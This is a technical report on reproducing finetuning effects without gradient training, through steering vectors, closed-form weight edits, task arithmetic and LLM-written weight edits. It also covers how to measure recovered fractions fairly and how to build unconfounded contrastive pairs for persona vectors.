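# Reproducing finetuning results by editing weights and activations without gradient training

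## Weights, activations and what finetuning does to them

Finetuning is the further training of a neural network after its main training. Developers repeatedly show the network new examples, measure its error on them and shift its weights slightly to reduce the error. They use finetuning to give a language model a trait such as bluntness, add or correct a fact, teach a skill such as translating in a fixed format, or remove a fault such as a habit of flattering the user. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for ways to get the same result without this training, by calculating a change to the network and applying it directly.

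### The parts an edit can touch

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Weights are the stored numbers that define the network, arranged in large tables called weight matrices. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular text. Running a text through the network once is called a forward pass, and it doesn't change the weights.

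Each token's vector goes through a stack of layers. A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

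where $h$ is the residual stream. The attention module, Attn, carries information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on each position separately, and often does the work of recalling facts. At any depth the stream therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything that every module has added so far. (The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step that matters little for this picture.) For a sense of size, the small model that Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, edit has a stream 896 numbers wide, 24 layers and 494 million weights.

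Both modules end with a matrix multiplication. An attention head multiplies its result by an output matrix. The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and the $b$'s are constants, so its last matrix is $W_2$. If $W$ is a module's last matrix and $x$ is the input to that matrix, the module adds $Wx$ to the stream, plus the constant $b_2$ in the case of the MLP.

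Take a stream only two numbers wide, standing at $(3, 2)$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wx = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The stream moves to $(4, 1)$. Suppose the model would behave as its developers want if the stream were at $(4, 4)$. There are several ways to add the missing $(0, 3)$.

One can add $(0,3)$ to the stream each time the model runs. That is a steering vector: the weights stay as they were, and the push arrives whatever the input. Or one can change $W$ by adding the matrix

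$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a rank-one edit, the product of one column and one row. For $x = (1,2)$ it contributes $(0,3)$. For $x = (2,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $(1,2)$, it contributes nothing, whereas the steering vector would still have its full effect. The change is in the direction of the column, and the row determines which inputs trigger it.

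For one matrix and one example, finetuning gradually reaches the same weights as the formula. With half the squared gap as the error and a step size of 0.1, the first gradient step adds $0.1$ times the gap times $x$, and the gap falls from 3 to 1.5. Each later step halves it again, and the updates add up to the $\Delta W$ above.

The hard part is finding the target, $(0,3)$ in the example. In a real network, nobody knows in advance what the stream should be at layer 12 to produce the right final answer. Finetuning solves this with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error to calculate how every weight should change. A method without training has to get its target from another source, such as a comparison of activations, a prompt that already produces the behaviour, or another model. It helps that models sometimes encode a recognisable concept as a direction in activation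 space, as Barez and colleagues describe. They add that a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of several ways the model represents it.

### Full finetuning and LoRA

Full finetuning moves every weight, and for every weight the computer has to hold a gradient and some running averages as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory for a model of 70 billion weights at more than 560 gigabytes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual economy. It freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

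$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 16 means training 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million that full finetuning would train.

How much quality LoRA loses compared with full finetuning is still somewhat disputed. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches full finetuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the data outgrows the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers, LoRA matched full finetuning even at rank one. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects results less favourable to LoRA, including a deficit of 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points in tests that gave both methods the same training procedure and 10 to 20 random seeds.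 It also cites a 2024 study of Llama-2-7B by Biderman and colleagues, which found that capturing 90% of the variance in full finetuning's weight change takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. Together, these findings suggest that a much smaller change than the one full finetuning makes will often produce nearly the same behaviour, and writing the change by hand depends on something like this being true.

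### Three grades of "without gradients"

Papers use "training-free" and "gradient-free" loosely, so this report separates three grades. These leave out the model's original training, since all the methods start from a trained model.

Grade one methods use no gradients at any stage. An early example is activation addition (Turner and colleagues, 2023), which runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to the residual stream in later runs. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar difference into rank-one edits of the attention output matrices, using only forward passes.

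Weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model inspects another network and writes or edits its weights, also belongs here. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the term to a blog post that MIT's computer science and AI laboratory published on 2 November 2026. In that work, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), an edit to 131,072 weights raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Skianis and Likas enforce the grade-one rule in software: their system rejects any code that enables gradients, calls an optimiser or runs a training loop, and the editor may run the network at most 50 times. The fit is imperfect because the editor itself learned by gradient descent and can use that learning in its edits. Skianis and Likas found their editors typing in extra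 example pairs from what they had already learned.

Grade two methods use no gradients during the edit but reuse something that somebody trained earlier for the purpose. The standard case is task arithmetic (Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which subtracts a model's original weights from its finetuned weights and adds the resulting task vector to a model that lacks the behaviour. Perin and colleagues object that every new trait then requires its own finetuned model. Hypernetworks, which are networks that output weights for other networks, also belong to this grade when someone has trained them for the job; *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. Grade two methods save work only if the trained part already exists or will be reused for many edits.

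In grade three, a gradient search finds one small quantity and a formula uses it to calculate the weight change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) established this approach in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with ROME, which can make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. A gradient search finds the vector that one MLP must output for the model to produce the new fact, which corresponds to the target in the two-number example. Algebra then gives the rank-one weight change that produces this vector. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes ROME and its successor, which edits many facts at once, as combining forward-pass statistics with gradient-optimised target vectors. These methods are not strictly gradient-free, although they are sometimes classified that way, because the search still needs backpropagation through the model, if only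 to find a single vector.

The work of 2022 and 2023 had forerunners. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point to image generators, where researchers could change a facial expression by moving the internal vector along a line. They also mention the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit in a language model. Researchers could control the mood of the text by fixing that unit's value.

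### Training by other means

Finished LoRA adapters and trained steering vectors, such as those that ReFT (representation finetuning) fits by gradient descent, do not count as edits in this report, because gradient steps on examples produced all their values. Both still resemble edits, especially the LoRA adapter, which is a small, separable, low-rank change to the weights.

Steering vectors fitted by training show what an edit could achieve. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fitted steering vectors to imitate image generators that had gone through reinforcement learning, using at most 1,500 training updates per fit. The vectors recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. For one reward, based on text recognition, two fits reached the same gain with different vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.33, where 1 would mean the same direction).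 So a good enough vector exists, and probably many do, but these results don't show whether anyone could have computed one without the reinforcement learning.

Some methods train without backpropagation. Evolution strategies add random noise to all the weights, score the result, repeat this for a population of $N$ noisy copies, and then move the weights toward the noise that scored well:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{a}{N}\left(s_1 z_1 + s_2 z_2 + \dots + s_N z_N\right)$$

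where $w$ stands for the weights, $z_1$ for the noise in the first copy, $s_1$ for that copy's normalised score (and so on up to copy $N$) and $a$ for the step size. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, ran this on models with billions of weights and only 30 copies per round. On Countdown, a puzzle of building a target number from given ones, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model went from 10.0% to 60.5%, against 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning run. Zeroth-order methods are close relatives. The best known, MeZO, compares the error at two nearby settings of the weights and takes a step along the slope it finds, which by the account in *AGZO* (2026) cuts the memory for finetuning about fourfold. But this is still gradient descent with an estimated gradient, as *GRZO* (2026) states outright. The loop of many small steps, each scored on examples, remains.

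Other searches don't even estimate the language model's gradient. *Neural Thickets* (2026) perturbs the weights at random many times, keeps the best few models and combines their answers by voting. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the adapter to between one and eight numbers and searches for good values with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose what to try next. With four numbers or fewer, this matched or beat GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, using about 30% of its training computation. Both methods differ from an edit because they find the change by trying candidates and keeping what scores well, rather than by working out what the change should be.

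In practice, editing a network without gradient training can still involve some search. Perin and colleagues try several strengths for their edit and report the one that produces the strongest trait while leaving the text coherent. A language model that can run the network 50 times can do a fair amount of trial and error, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit which raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. Still, trying a few values for one setting involves far less search than looking for the change itself.

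### Why anyone wants this

Most papers put cost and speed first among their reasons for avoiding gradient training. Computing a steering vector from a difference of activations takes some forward passes and a subtraction, while even LoRA needs a training pipeline and someone to tune it, as Ostermann and colleagues point out. The argument is weaker for weight-space programming, where a frontier model may take 80 turns to repair a network small enough to finetune with little compute.

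Having few examples handicaps finetuning on hard tasks, but evidently not on the six simple tasks that Skianis and Likas tested, such as naming the antonym of a word. They gave their editors 16 example pairs for each task. The unedited model scored close to zero, and the finished edits by two Claude models averaged 88.5% and 90.4%. LoRA, trained on the same 16 pairs, reached 87.9%, so these results are not a strong case for editing over finetuning.

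Edits are easier to undo than full finetuning, but not easier than LoRA. One can undo steering by no longer adding the vector, a weight edit by subtracting it, and a LoRA adapter just as easily by removing it. Perin and colleagues stress that a weight edit also keeps the model's forward pass standard, so software built to serve the original model fast can serve the edited one too.

The most distinctive reason to edit weights directly is to know what changed. Full finetuning shifts all 494 million weights of the small Qwen model by amounts that no one can interpret. The median edit by Fable 5.1, one of the Claude models, changed 8,512 of them. In 47 of the sparser edits, Skianis and Likas could read part of what the editors had written, and in 37 of those the readable part alone was enough to keep the accuracy. But the typical edit by Opus 5.5, the other Claude model, changed over four million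 weights. Barez and colleagues also caution that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee reliable control over it, and this applies even to the sparse, readable edits.

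## Choosing the result to match and the finetuned model to compare with

A usable goal for an edit specifies the behaviour to change, how to score it, the inputs on which it should change, and how much of the model's other ability the developer is willing to lose. "Make the model flatter people less" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether the edit had met it. A more precise goal would be to bring the average flattery score down from 60 to below 20 when a user states an opinion, while losing no more than two points on a mathematics test and keeping the answers as coherent as before.

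The choice of inputs strongly affects the result. Skianis and Likas showed their editors the exact prompt format used in the test. When they put the same tasks in a question-and-answer format, the accuracy of Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%. They then told another editor, GPT-6 Astra, that its score would be the average over four wordings. The average accuracy of its edits rose from 32% to 78%, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. On five further wordings that the editor had not seen, its edits scored 20.9%, about as low as the finetuned models (17.1% to 29.8%).

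The kind of result wanted largely decides which edit people try first:

| Result wanted | Example | Edit usually tried | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait or style | Blunter answers | Steering vector from a difference in means, or the same direction written into the weights | Strength of the trait, coherence of the text |
| Single fact | Space Needle in Paris | Closed-form edit to an MLP matrix | The new answer under rewording, neighbouring facts |
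| Task skill | Naming the antonym of a word | Vector copied from a prompt with examples, task vector from another model, or an edit by a language model | Accuracy on unseen items and wordings |
| Fault removal | No more endless repetition | Subtracted direction, or a small edit by a language model | How often the fault occurs, and whether a simpler fix does as well |
| New ability | An action the model has never performed | Weight changes computed by a program that a language model writes | Success on unseen cases, and on the old tasks |

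The chances of success differ from row to row. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on five categories of behaviour. Steering matched or beat prompting on personality and misaligned behaviour, but did much worse on public figures, where the behaviour depends on knowledge. New abilities are a recent target. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tries to add them with programs of the kind in the last row.

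An edit can raise a model's score by removing a fault rather than adding an ability. The weight-space programming edit raised a small model's mathematics score by about 40 points. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports that 93% of the unedited model's answers had hit the length limit because its reasoning looped, and that the edit let them finish. Similar edits barely helped another small model that rarely looped. The natural comparison for this edit is therefore another way of stopping loops.

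### The recovered fraction

Once there is a finetuned model to match, the recovered fraction gives the edit's gain as a share of the finetuned model's gain:

$$R = \frac{\text{edit} - \text{base}}{\text{finetuned} - \text{base}}$$

Each term is a score on the same test, and "base" is the unedited model. If the base model scores 20 out of 100 for bluntness, the finetuned model 80 and the edited model 65, then $R = 45/60 = 0.75$. $R$ is 0 if the edit doesn't change the score, negative if it moves the score in the wrong direction, and above 1 if it changes the score more than finetuning does. The formula also works when the aim is to lower a score, since both differences are then negative.

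Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used this measure on nine pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained to reason at length. They added steering vectors to the base model at selected points in its answers. On average, this recovered about 76% of the gap when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's solutions. In one especially clean comparison, both reasoning models started from the same 32-billion-weight model and had similar scores on a mathematics test (95.8% and 97.5%). Steering recovered 60% of the gap for the reinforcement-learning model and 15% for the imitation-trained one.

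The way developers trained the comparison model can matter as much as the quality of the edit. Venhoff and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones, though they allow that better vectors might narrow the difference. They fitted their vectors by gradient descent and ran the finetuned model alongside to determine when to apply them.

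Their results also show that $R$ is unstable when the gap is small. For the smallest model, the scores on one test were 28.8% (base), 39.2% (steered) and 38.5% (finetuned), which gives a recovery of 107%. If the steered score had been one point higher, $R$ would have risen by about ten percentage points.

A weak finetuned model inflates $R$. In the bluntness example, if careless training had brought the finetuned model only to 50, the same edit would have an $R$ of 1.5. Something similar happened when Perin and colleagues made a Qwen model more sycophantic. The base model scored 4.35 and their edit scored 89.78. Ordinary finetuning on sycophantic answers reached 60.13, so $R$ is 1.53. A second method finetunes one copy towards the trait and another away from it, then adds the scaled difference to the original weights. It reached 91.02, so $R$ is only 0.99 using that model for comparison.

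The right comparison depends on how much damage is acceptable. At the strength Perin and colleagues chose, the second method lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 14.7 points. The edit lowered it by 1.1 points and ordinary finetuning by 0.4. A developer who accepts a drop of at most two points would have to reject the second method's 91.02 model or try it at a lower strength.

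The other way to inflate $R$ is to make the edit too strong. Suppose doubling the strength of a steering vector raises the bluntness score from 65 to 78. $R$ is now 0.97, but the model may be repeating one rude word for a paragraph, which a judge could well rate as blunt. Steering often damages text in this way. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, and often strayed from the question.

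Standard tests can miss this damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) measured steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For every persona except hallucination, the score fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not reliably track the loss of coherence either. Any limit on damage therefore needs to be based on direct ratings of the answers.

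Perin and colleagues set such a limit, at a coherence of 70 out of 100. Their two edits for an "evil" trait ended with coherence scores of 70.55 and 70.93, so a stricter limit would probably have lowered the reported trait scores. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) handles this better by finding the steering strength at which each method has a coherence of 80 and comparing the trait scores there. It also reports results on AxBench, a steering benchmark whose score combines the presence of the concept with fluency and relevance. A curve of trait against damage, as in *Steer2Edit* (2026), is better still because readers can apply their own limit.

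Even a fairly measured $R$ of 1 means only that the average scores are equal. Skianis and Likas also compared individual outputs, and their edited models gave the same output as the original model with examples in its prompt on 83% to 85% of test items.

### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair comparison, the edit and the finetuning get the same examples, number of attempts and limit on damage. The finetuning must be properly tuned, the comparison should include a plain prompt as another baseline, and the final test must use inputs that weren't used to make or choose either model. Li and colleagues come close to this. They gave each method the same labelled examples, eight configurations and eight checks, applied one rule on lost accuracy, and ran a separate final test. Most other comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

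*Steer2Edit* finetunes only on the half of its steering-vector data that shows the wanted behaviour. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses one dataset to find the steering vector and another to tune its strength, but trains LoRA and ReFT only on the second. The first dataset has labelled prompts without answers to imitate, which is a practical reason to leave it out, but the steering methods still use more data.

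When a language model does the editing, it is harder to give both methods equal data because the editor can already do the tasks. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, much of what looked like skill at editing was due to extra data. When they allowed no task data beyond the 16 supplied pairs, the score for GPT-6 Astra's edits fell from 92.6% to 81.0%, below the finetuning baselines at 86.5% to 88.2%. When they instead gave LoRA the extra pairs that editors had written, its score rose from 87.9% to 90.7%.

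**Attempts.** Perin and colleagues tried five strengths for their own edit, 125 configurations for Steer2Edit and 11 strengths for the two-copy finetuning method, but only one setup for ordinary finetuning, which gave the other methods more chances of a lucky score. Failed attempts also have to count. In Skianis and Likas's study, the 90.4% average for Opus 5.5 covers only the 14 of 18 runs that finished. With the other four scored as the editor left them, the average is 80.5%, and $R$ against LoRA falls from 1.03 to 0.92.

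Finetuning is sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) looked at 64 papers proposing improvements to LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. Lee, Ko and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine of its variants separately. The best learning rates differed by up to tenfold between methods, but the best scores were all within 1% to 2% of each other. Beating an untuned LoRA by a few points is therefore very weak evidence that an edit would beat a tuned one.

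Research on fact editing had a worse version of this problem. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that earlier studies trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. When they instead made several passes through the whole set, as is normal in finetuning, success on 1,000 facts in a Llama model rose from 75.3% to 99.7% for one finetuning method and from 3.8% to 90.5% for another. After they also chose better layers to train, finetuning beat the leading editing methods by a wide margin. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for knowledge in longer, free-form text. Older claims that editing facts works better than finetuning deserve little trust unless someone has repeated them with a proper finetuning baseline.

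Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort, so an edit should offer something that the instruction doesn't. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a simple prompt raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's behaviour score from 2.78 to 2.98 with no loss of accuracy or coherence. Automatic steering raised the score to 3.34, but accuracy dropped by 19.9 points and coherence fell from 4.62 to 2.24. Skianis and Likas acknowledge that they didn't test a prompt that states the task in words. Their unedited model failed mostly by copying its input, and a plain instruction might have fixed some of those failures.

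A prompted model can also replace a missing finetuned model in the comparison. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a model with a malicious system prompt as the bottom of the scale and the same model with an aligned prompt as the top. It then measures how much of the gap steering closes while keeping at least 90% of the coherence.

When the result to match is the removal of a fault, changing a generation setting may be a simple baseline. *Steering Out of the Loop* (2026) compares the mathematics edit with several simple fixes, including a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse recent words. On answers that both methods finished, the edit was 4.6 points more accurate on one mathematics test and 0.8 points less accurate on another, a difference within the margin of error. This comparison leaves out answers that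 only one method finished, but it shows a far smaller advantage for the edit than the 40-point jump suggests.

Held-out questions in the same format as the original ones are a weak test. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) includes an edit that makes a model state that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English, then has the model complete a sentence about what her mother language is *not*. If the model still answers "English", the edit has probably linked her name to the word without encoding the fact. The test set also needs to be large enough to give a precise score. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* uses 50 test prompts per task, so a pass-or-fail score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

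### Steering rated as a form of adaptation

A recovered fraction doesn't measure practical matters such as the resources a method needs and how easily one can undo the change. Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria that also cover these. They argue that adaptation includes any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new needs, whether it acts on weights, inputs or activations. On their view, steering therefore belongs in the same comparison as finetuning and prompting. In their ratings, a plus means that published work commonly demonstrates the quality, a minus means that it regularly reports a limitation or drawback, and a zero means that the evidence is mixed or thin.

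| Criterion | Prompting | Full finetuning | LoRA | Steering by difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable across runs and similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation: works in new settings | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity: leaves other behaviour alone | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability: combines with other changes | + | − | + | 0 |
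| Usability | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + |

Based on this, they recommend finetuning for broad, lasting changes, prompts for quick exploration, and steering for temporary or context-dependent changes.

Ostermann and colleagues based the ratings on other people's papers, ran no new experiments, and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". Some ratings rest on measurements. For data efficiency, they cite a finding that steering vectors stabilize after about 80 to 100 contrasting pairs. Other ratings are closer to argument. Full finetuning gets a minus for reversibility because, they argue, undoing it means retraining from the base model, but anyone who kept a copy of the original weights can load it instead. LoRA gets a plus for composability, although they write in the main text that combining several LoRA modules cleanly "remains challenging". Part of their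 evidence that steering vectors can be combined is the 2022 work on task arithmetic, which added changes to weights, not activations.

Ostermann and colleagues also judge reliability differently for different methods. They do not give prompting a plus because small changes in phrasing alter the results. According to a 2024 study they cite, steering by difference in means can also be brittle to prompt changes, but they count this against its generalisation and judge its reliability only on data like the original examples. By the standard they apply to prompting, steering would get a zero for reliability.

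Its plus for specificity has even weaker support. It rests mainly on a drop of only 2% to 4% on MMLU, but in *Steering at the Source*, MMLU scores barely changed even though the generated text degraded badly. Ostermann and colleagues themselves call for shared benchmarks that test steering, prompting and finetuning side by side and measure unintended effects.

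## Finding a direction for a behaviour from contrasting examples

To make a model blunter without training it, one needs a vector that points from its activations on polite answers to its activations on blunt ones. According to *Selective Steering* (2026), the most established way to find such a vector is the difference in means. One records the model's activations on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the work and most of the mistakes are in choosing the examples.

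### From one pair of prompts to persona vectors

Activation addition (2023) computed its "Love" minus "Hate" vector from a single pair of prompts, so the vector also captured any quirks in their wording. In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues replaced the single pair with a dataset of multiple-choice questions and called the method contrastive activation addition. As Im and Li (2025) describe in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two versions.

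Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published at Anthropic in 2025, use free-form answers that the model writes itself. The pipeline needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Its main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, reused the procedure with small changes. It runs as follows:

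1. Write instructions that bring out the trait, in five phrasings, and opposite instructions that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under each phrasing, which gives 100 answers per side. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the failures. *Persona Matters* (2026) sets the bar at 50 on both scores.
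4. Run the model on each remaining question and answer, and average the residual stream at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of the answer.
5. Average over the answers on each side and subtract.

In the notation of Perin and colleagues, slightly simplified, the result is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_+}\bar h_\ell(x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_-}\bar h_\ell(x,y)$$

where $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the question–answer pairs that survive on each side, and $\bar h_\ell(x,y)$ is the average activation over the tokens of answer $y$ to question $x$. Averaging within each answer first means that a long answer counts no more than a short one.

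The judge is needed because models don't always follow instructions. If a model refuses to play an evil character, its refusal would otherwise go into the "evil" average and blur the difference. Because the judge filters out such responses, the pipeline can only extract a trait that the model can already express when asked. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the pipeline to saved copies of the language model OLMo-3 from different points in its original training. They could extract a working "evil" vector from very early copies, but humour had barely emerged by the end of that training.

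One study checked a vector by adding it while the model answered 20 neutral questions not used for extraction, then having a judge compare the answers with unsteered ones. It used random and shuffled vectors as controls and compared the judge's scores with human ratings. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) also requires a vector to change its target behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as it changes any other behaviour in the test set. A vector can also fail to produce its target behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) built vectors for 58 concepts and had to drop the one for "xylophones" because it didn't make the model talk about xylophones.

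### Confounded directions

The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two groups, whether or not anyone wanted it. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers. The first rises with bluntness, the second depends on the topic and the third rises with the length of the answer. (A real model spreads such properties over thousands of unlabelled numbers.) The model answers one question about cooking and one about tax, and its blunt answers are short:

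| Question | Blunt | Polite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 5) | (2, 0, −4) |
| Tax | (3, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 5) | (2, 0, −4) |

The average difference is $(2, 0, -4)$. The topic component is zero because each question appears on both sides. The length component is twice as large as the bluntness component, so adding this vector would mainly shorten the answers. A hundred more pairs like these would give the same vector, because the blunt answer is always shorter.

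Now suppose both instructions also ask for about three sentences:

| Question | Blunt | Polite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (3, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 4) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Tax | (3, 4, 4) | (1, 4, 3) | (2, 0, 1) |

The average is now $(2, 0, 0)$, which is pure bluntness. The lengths still differ within each pair, but the differences have opposite signs and cancel.

Confounds in real data can be harder to spot. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where prompts such as "young woman" and "old man" produce an age direction that also changes the person's gender. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler case. Models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and on the contradiction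 items, the right answer was almost always the one that said "contradiction". A vector from wrong to right answers on these items would therefore capture a preference for that label, and might have nothing to do with reasoning.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much a confound weakens steering by deliberately drawing about 90% of the examples for ten concepts from a single cluster of topics. The steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vectors pointed largely towards the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849). Each vector in this test was the average for one concept minus the average over all concepts. Pairs that answer the same question would have cancelled much of the topic, so the score should drop less with a well-built set of pairs.

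### Building better pairs

The simplest protection against unrelated differences between the contrasting examples is to use the same question for both, as the persona vectors method does. Stricter designs also control the wording. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences that differ in one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects per concept. Changing one word is rarely enough to express a personality trait, so *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and syntax.

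Strict matching rules out many candidate pairs. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors that push a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each side of a pair is a list of clues to one of the two words. A pair is discarded if the lists differ by more than two tokens in length, if a clue gives the word away, if a second language model finds other faults, or if the model's activations don't separate the two sides. About 130 of 500 candidates remain.

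The two examples in a multiple-choice pair differ only in the final letter, but they are unlike the open-ended answers that the vector will later have to change. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) compared vectors from multiple-choice pairs with vectors from free-form answers. They wanted models that read both images and text to notice ambiguous questions, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. The multiple-choice vectors worked more consistently across three models and two datasets. However, Riedler and colleagues chose the layers using the multiple-choice vectors and then reused those layers for the free-form ones, which may have favoured the multiple-choice vectors.

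The answer letter could have been a confound, so Riedler and colleagues tested how well the activations separated answers by letter and by behaviour. In early layers, the letter was easy to read from the activations. In the layers where they applied the vector, separation by letter was at chance (at most 50.2%), while separation by behaviour was at least 99.2%.

It is also possible to clean a vector afterwards. If $u$ is a unit vector along the unwanted direction, then

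$$v' = v - u\,(u \cdot v)$$

removes it. With $u = (0, 0, 1)$, this turns the confounded $(2, 0, -4)$ into $(2, 0, 0)$. Usually, though, nobody knows $u$. Xenos and colleagues get around this by comparing the target concept with other concepts. For each concept $c$ they compute a matrix $S_c$ that records how far its activations spread in every direction from the average over all concepts. They then form

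$$A = S_{\text{target}} - \frac{r}{n}\left(S_1 + \dots + S_n\right)$$

where $S_1$ to $S_n$ belong to the other concepts and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise shared variation. The leading eigenvectors of $A$ are the directions in which the target varies a lot and the others vary little. Xenos and colleagues keep only the part of the steering vector that lies along these.

With the planted topic, this method still scored 0.543. In the main test on Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.84 on AxBench, against 0.48 for the plain difference in means. Part of that gain came from tuning the settings for each concept. With the same settings for every concept, it scored 0.70. A short instruction in the prompt scored 1.03, so cleaner vectors narrowed the gap to prompting on this benchmark but did not close it.

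### Layer, tokens, examples and scale

Middle layers usually work best. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Im and Li found that steering improved up to about layer 13 and then got worse, and that the residual stream was the best of four places to read activations. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway up. Since one forward pass yields the activations at every layer, finding a vector for each layer and choosing between them on held-out questions takes little compute.

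The choice of token can matter just as much. For multiple-choice pairs it has to be the final letter, because everything before it is identical. For free-form answers, averaging over the whole answer seems safer. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that vectors taken from only the first, middle or last five tokens were all clearly weaker than this average. Using the last token alone is risky because it may reflect little more than punctuation, as *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) notes.

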